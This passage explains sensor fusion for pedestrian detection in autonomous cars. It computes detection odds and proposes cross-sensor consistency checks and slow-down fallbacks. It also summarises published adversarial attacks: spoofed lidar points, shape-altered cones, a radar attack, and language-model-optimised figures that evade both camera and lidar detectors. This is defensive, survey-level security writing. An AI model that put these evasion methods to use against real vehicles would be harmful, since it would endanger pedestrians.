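If the odds of a pedestrian at some point on the road start at 1 in 1,000, and a thermal camera with D = 0.9 and F = 0.001 reports one, the odds rise 900-fold to 0.9. If a visible-light camera that would detect 95 per cent of pedestrians by day reports nothing, the odds fall to 0.045, a probability of about 4 per cent. If the same camera detects only 40 per cent in the dark, the odds fall only to 0.54, a probability of about 35 per cent. When the cameras disagree in this way, the thermal camera is probably wrong by day, but at night there is still a serious chance that a pedestrian is there.

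A hiding pattern can make the software give too much weight to the thermal camera's failure to detect anyone. Suppose a lidar with D = 0.8 and F = 0.01 detects a person-shaped cluster, which raises the odds that a person is there to 0.08, but the thermal camera detects nothing. Because the camera normally detects 90 per cent of people, the software divides the odds by about ten and calculates a probability of 0.8 per cent. But if the person is wearing the two-camera clothing, which hid its wearers from the thermal detector 64.4 per cent of the time, the correct probability is about 5 per cent. The software's estimate is about six times too low because it uses the normal detection rate for its best night sensor.

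Hardly anyone wears such clothing, so the software's calculation would be right for almost everyone else. Distrusting the thermal camera in general would therefore make the car less safe. A better remedy is to stop the software from dismissing a solid object that lidar has found in the car's path just because the thermal camera did not detect it.

On a clear night, lidar is still a good check on the thermal camera. At night, fog or smoke can disable both the visible camera and the lidar, leaving only the thermal camera and a radar that can't reliably identify a person. A second thermal camera would add little. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that duplicating a sensor helps against random faults but not against an attack designed for that type of sensor. It also lists checks between vehicles that exchange data by radio, since another car may have a different view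 of the same person, but this would require a suitably equipped car nearby.

### Comparing the sensors object by object

A consistency check asks whether the sensors' measurements could describe the same object. Position is the simplest comparison. Software can calculate where each lidar cluster should appear in the thermal image, and how large it should be:

height in pixels = f × height in metres / distance

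With the 773-pixel focal length used earlier, a lidar cluster 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away should be about 44 pixels high in the thermal image. If the thermal detector has drawn no box there, the software can recheck that part of the image with a lower confidence threshold. This should detect some people wearing patterns like Yong and colleagues' patch. Applying the lower threshold only where lidar has found a person-sized object should limit the extra false detections.

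The size comparison can also expose a false pedestrian caused by a calibration error. An artefact that stays 44 pixels high would correspond to a person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres, but 0.85 metres tall at 15 metres. Lidar and radar should also detect nothing solid at that position.

Software can also estimate a tracked object's approach speed from successive thermal images and compare it with the speed that radar measures directly. A large difference suggests that the tracker has followed the wrong object or that one sensor's data are false.

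The number of objects on which the thermal camera and other sensors disagree helps identify the cause. A patterned coat affects the detection of only the person wearing it. If a heat lamp dims the whole thermal image, the thermal detector would simultaneously lose many objects that lidar is still tracking.

| Disagreement | Possible causes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar finds a person-sized object, thermal camera finds nobody | Post or bin; insulated or patterned clothing | Slow down and treat it as a possible person |
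| Thermal camera finds a person, lidar and radar find nothing | Calibration error or reflection; a real person in fog | Slow down, then check size and movement |
| Radar alone finds an object | Clutter; a person in thick fog | Slow down until a second measurement settles it |
| Many objects vanish from the thermal image together | Hot object in view; camera fault | Ignore missing thermal detections and limit speed |

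A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h over the 50 metres before a doubtful object loses less than three seconds. On a wet road, under the earlier braking assumptions, its stopping distance falls from 31 to 13 metres. The lower speed also gives the car more time to check the object with its sensors at a range where lidar returns more points.

If the car must drive without its thermal camera, it should go slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its remaining sensors reliably detect pedestrians. If that distance is 20 metres, the car should drive no faster than about 49 km/h on a dry road and 39 km/h on a wet one. If even that is unsafe, it should find a place to stop. For cameras and radar, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors for consistency, adjusting their weights, and falling back safely when one fails badly.

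An attacker could exploit these precautions by making the sensors disagree so that cars slow down. This would be a nuisance, and sharp braking could cause a rear-end collision, but slowing gently limits the harm. Aaryan and Zhou add that checks can fail against an attacker who controls the whole scene. They recommend testing how many real hazards a check discards when the other sensors are unreliable, as well as how many false ones it catches.

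Khan, Islam and Hasan found few studies of attacks on combined sensors and a lack of defences that account for consistency between the sensors. Some existing attacks were designed to make false measurements consistent.

### Attacks that make false measurements agree

A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. A 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this by adding false lidar points consistent with the camera image. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the attack defeated all eight detection systems tested, including those that combined a camera with lidar. Checking only that both sensors find a car in the same direction would not catch false points at the wrong distance.

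In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated matching false data in both sensors. They inserted images and point clusters of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded street scenes, at 20 to 40 metres. The detector reported the false object in 85.5 per cent of scenes, with an average confidence of 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

This is weaker evidence against combined sensors than it appears. The simulation assumed that an attacker had already deceived both sensors with precise timing, which would be very hard to do to a moving car. The detector, PointPillars, also uses only lidar in its original form. Without a comparison in which only the lidar data are false, it is unclear from the 85.5 per cent figure how much the camera's agreement contributed. The result still illustrates that no consistency check can reject false data that match in every respect it compares.

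### Objects hidden from several sensors

An attacker can hide a real object from both a camera and a lidar by altering its shape, which affects the data from both sensors. Cao and colleagues were the first to do this, in 2021. With full access to the detection software, they computed small changes to the shapes of ordinary road objects, such as traffic cones. In tests on recorded scenes, the systems in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI failed to detect the altered objects more than 90 per cent of the time.

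A lidar mounted on a real car missed a printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, the camera and lidar both missed the object at 85 to 90 per cent of positions. In 100 simulated drives, a car running Apollo always hit the altered cone and never hit an ordinary one. Even though they were simulated, these collisions are much stronger evidence of a danger on the road than a detection rate alone.

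Zhu, Miao and colleagues extended the attack to radar in 2024. Two small objects placed in the surroundings continuously hid another vehicle from a real test vehicle's combined camera, lidar and radar system. The attack required full knowledge of that system and preparation for a particular road. It shows that adding a third type of sensor doesn't guarantee detection, and that the hypothetical lidar in the worked example would help much less if an attacker had prepared for it too.

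In the newest study, from November 2026, Li and colleagues inserted 50 digital pedestrian-like figures into street scenes, 5 to 15 metres in front of the car, and viewed each from four directions. A language model repeatedly changed the figures' shape and appearance, using the confidence scores of a camera detector and a camera-lidar model. The table compares the share of views in which both detectors missed a figure with the share expected if their misses were independent.

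| Figure | Missed by camera detector | Missed by camera-lidar model | Missed by both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Random changes | 14.1% | 35.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| Designed against the camera detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| Designed against the camera-lidar model | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Designed against both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% | 65.3% |

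The two detectors together missed very few of the ordinary figures, even though both used the same camera images. When a figure was designed against only one detector, the other usually still detected it. Designing the figure against both raised the joint miss rate to 64 per cent. The figures also worked well when the researchers substituted a different camera-lidar model, with a joint miss rate of 66.2 per cent.

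With the random changes, the joint miss rate was nearly three times what it would have been if the two models' misses were independent, because the camera-lidar model also missed almost every figure that the camera detector missed. Misses could overlap in the same way for the two-camera clothing, in which case the true rate for both cameras would be closer to 61 than to 39 per cent.

The 96 per cent for the camera-lidar model probably overstates the danger. The researchers accepted a box only if it overlapped the true one by at least half in three dimensions. For a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide, a box just over 20 centimetres too far to the side fails that test, but a car would still brake for it. The attack was also entirely digital, with a new figure for each scene and up to 800 queries to the detectors. Making clothing that kept a computed shape on a walking person would be much harder.

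None of these camera-lidar attacks had to deceive a thermal camera. A traffic cone gives off little more heat than the road, so adding a thermal camera would not have helped much against Cao and colleagues' attack. A real person whose outline and clothing fooled a camera and a lidar would still be warm, so a thermal camera could expose the attack.
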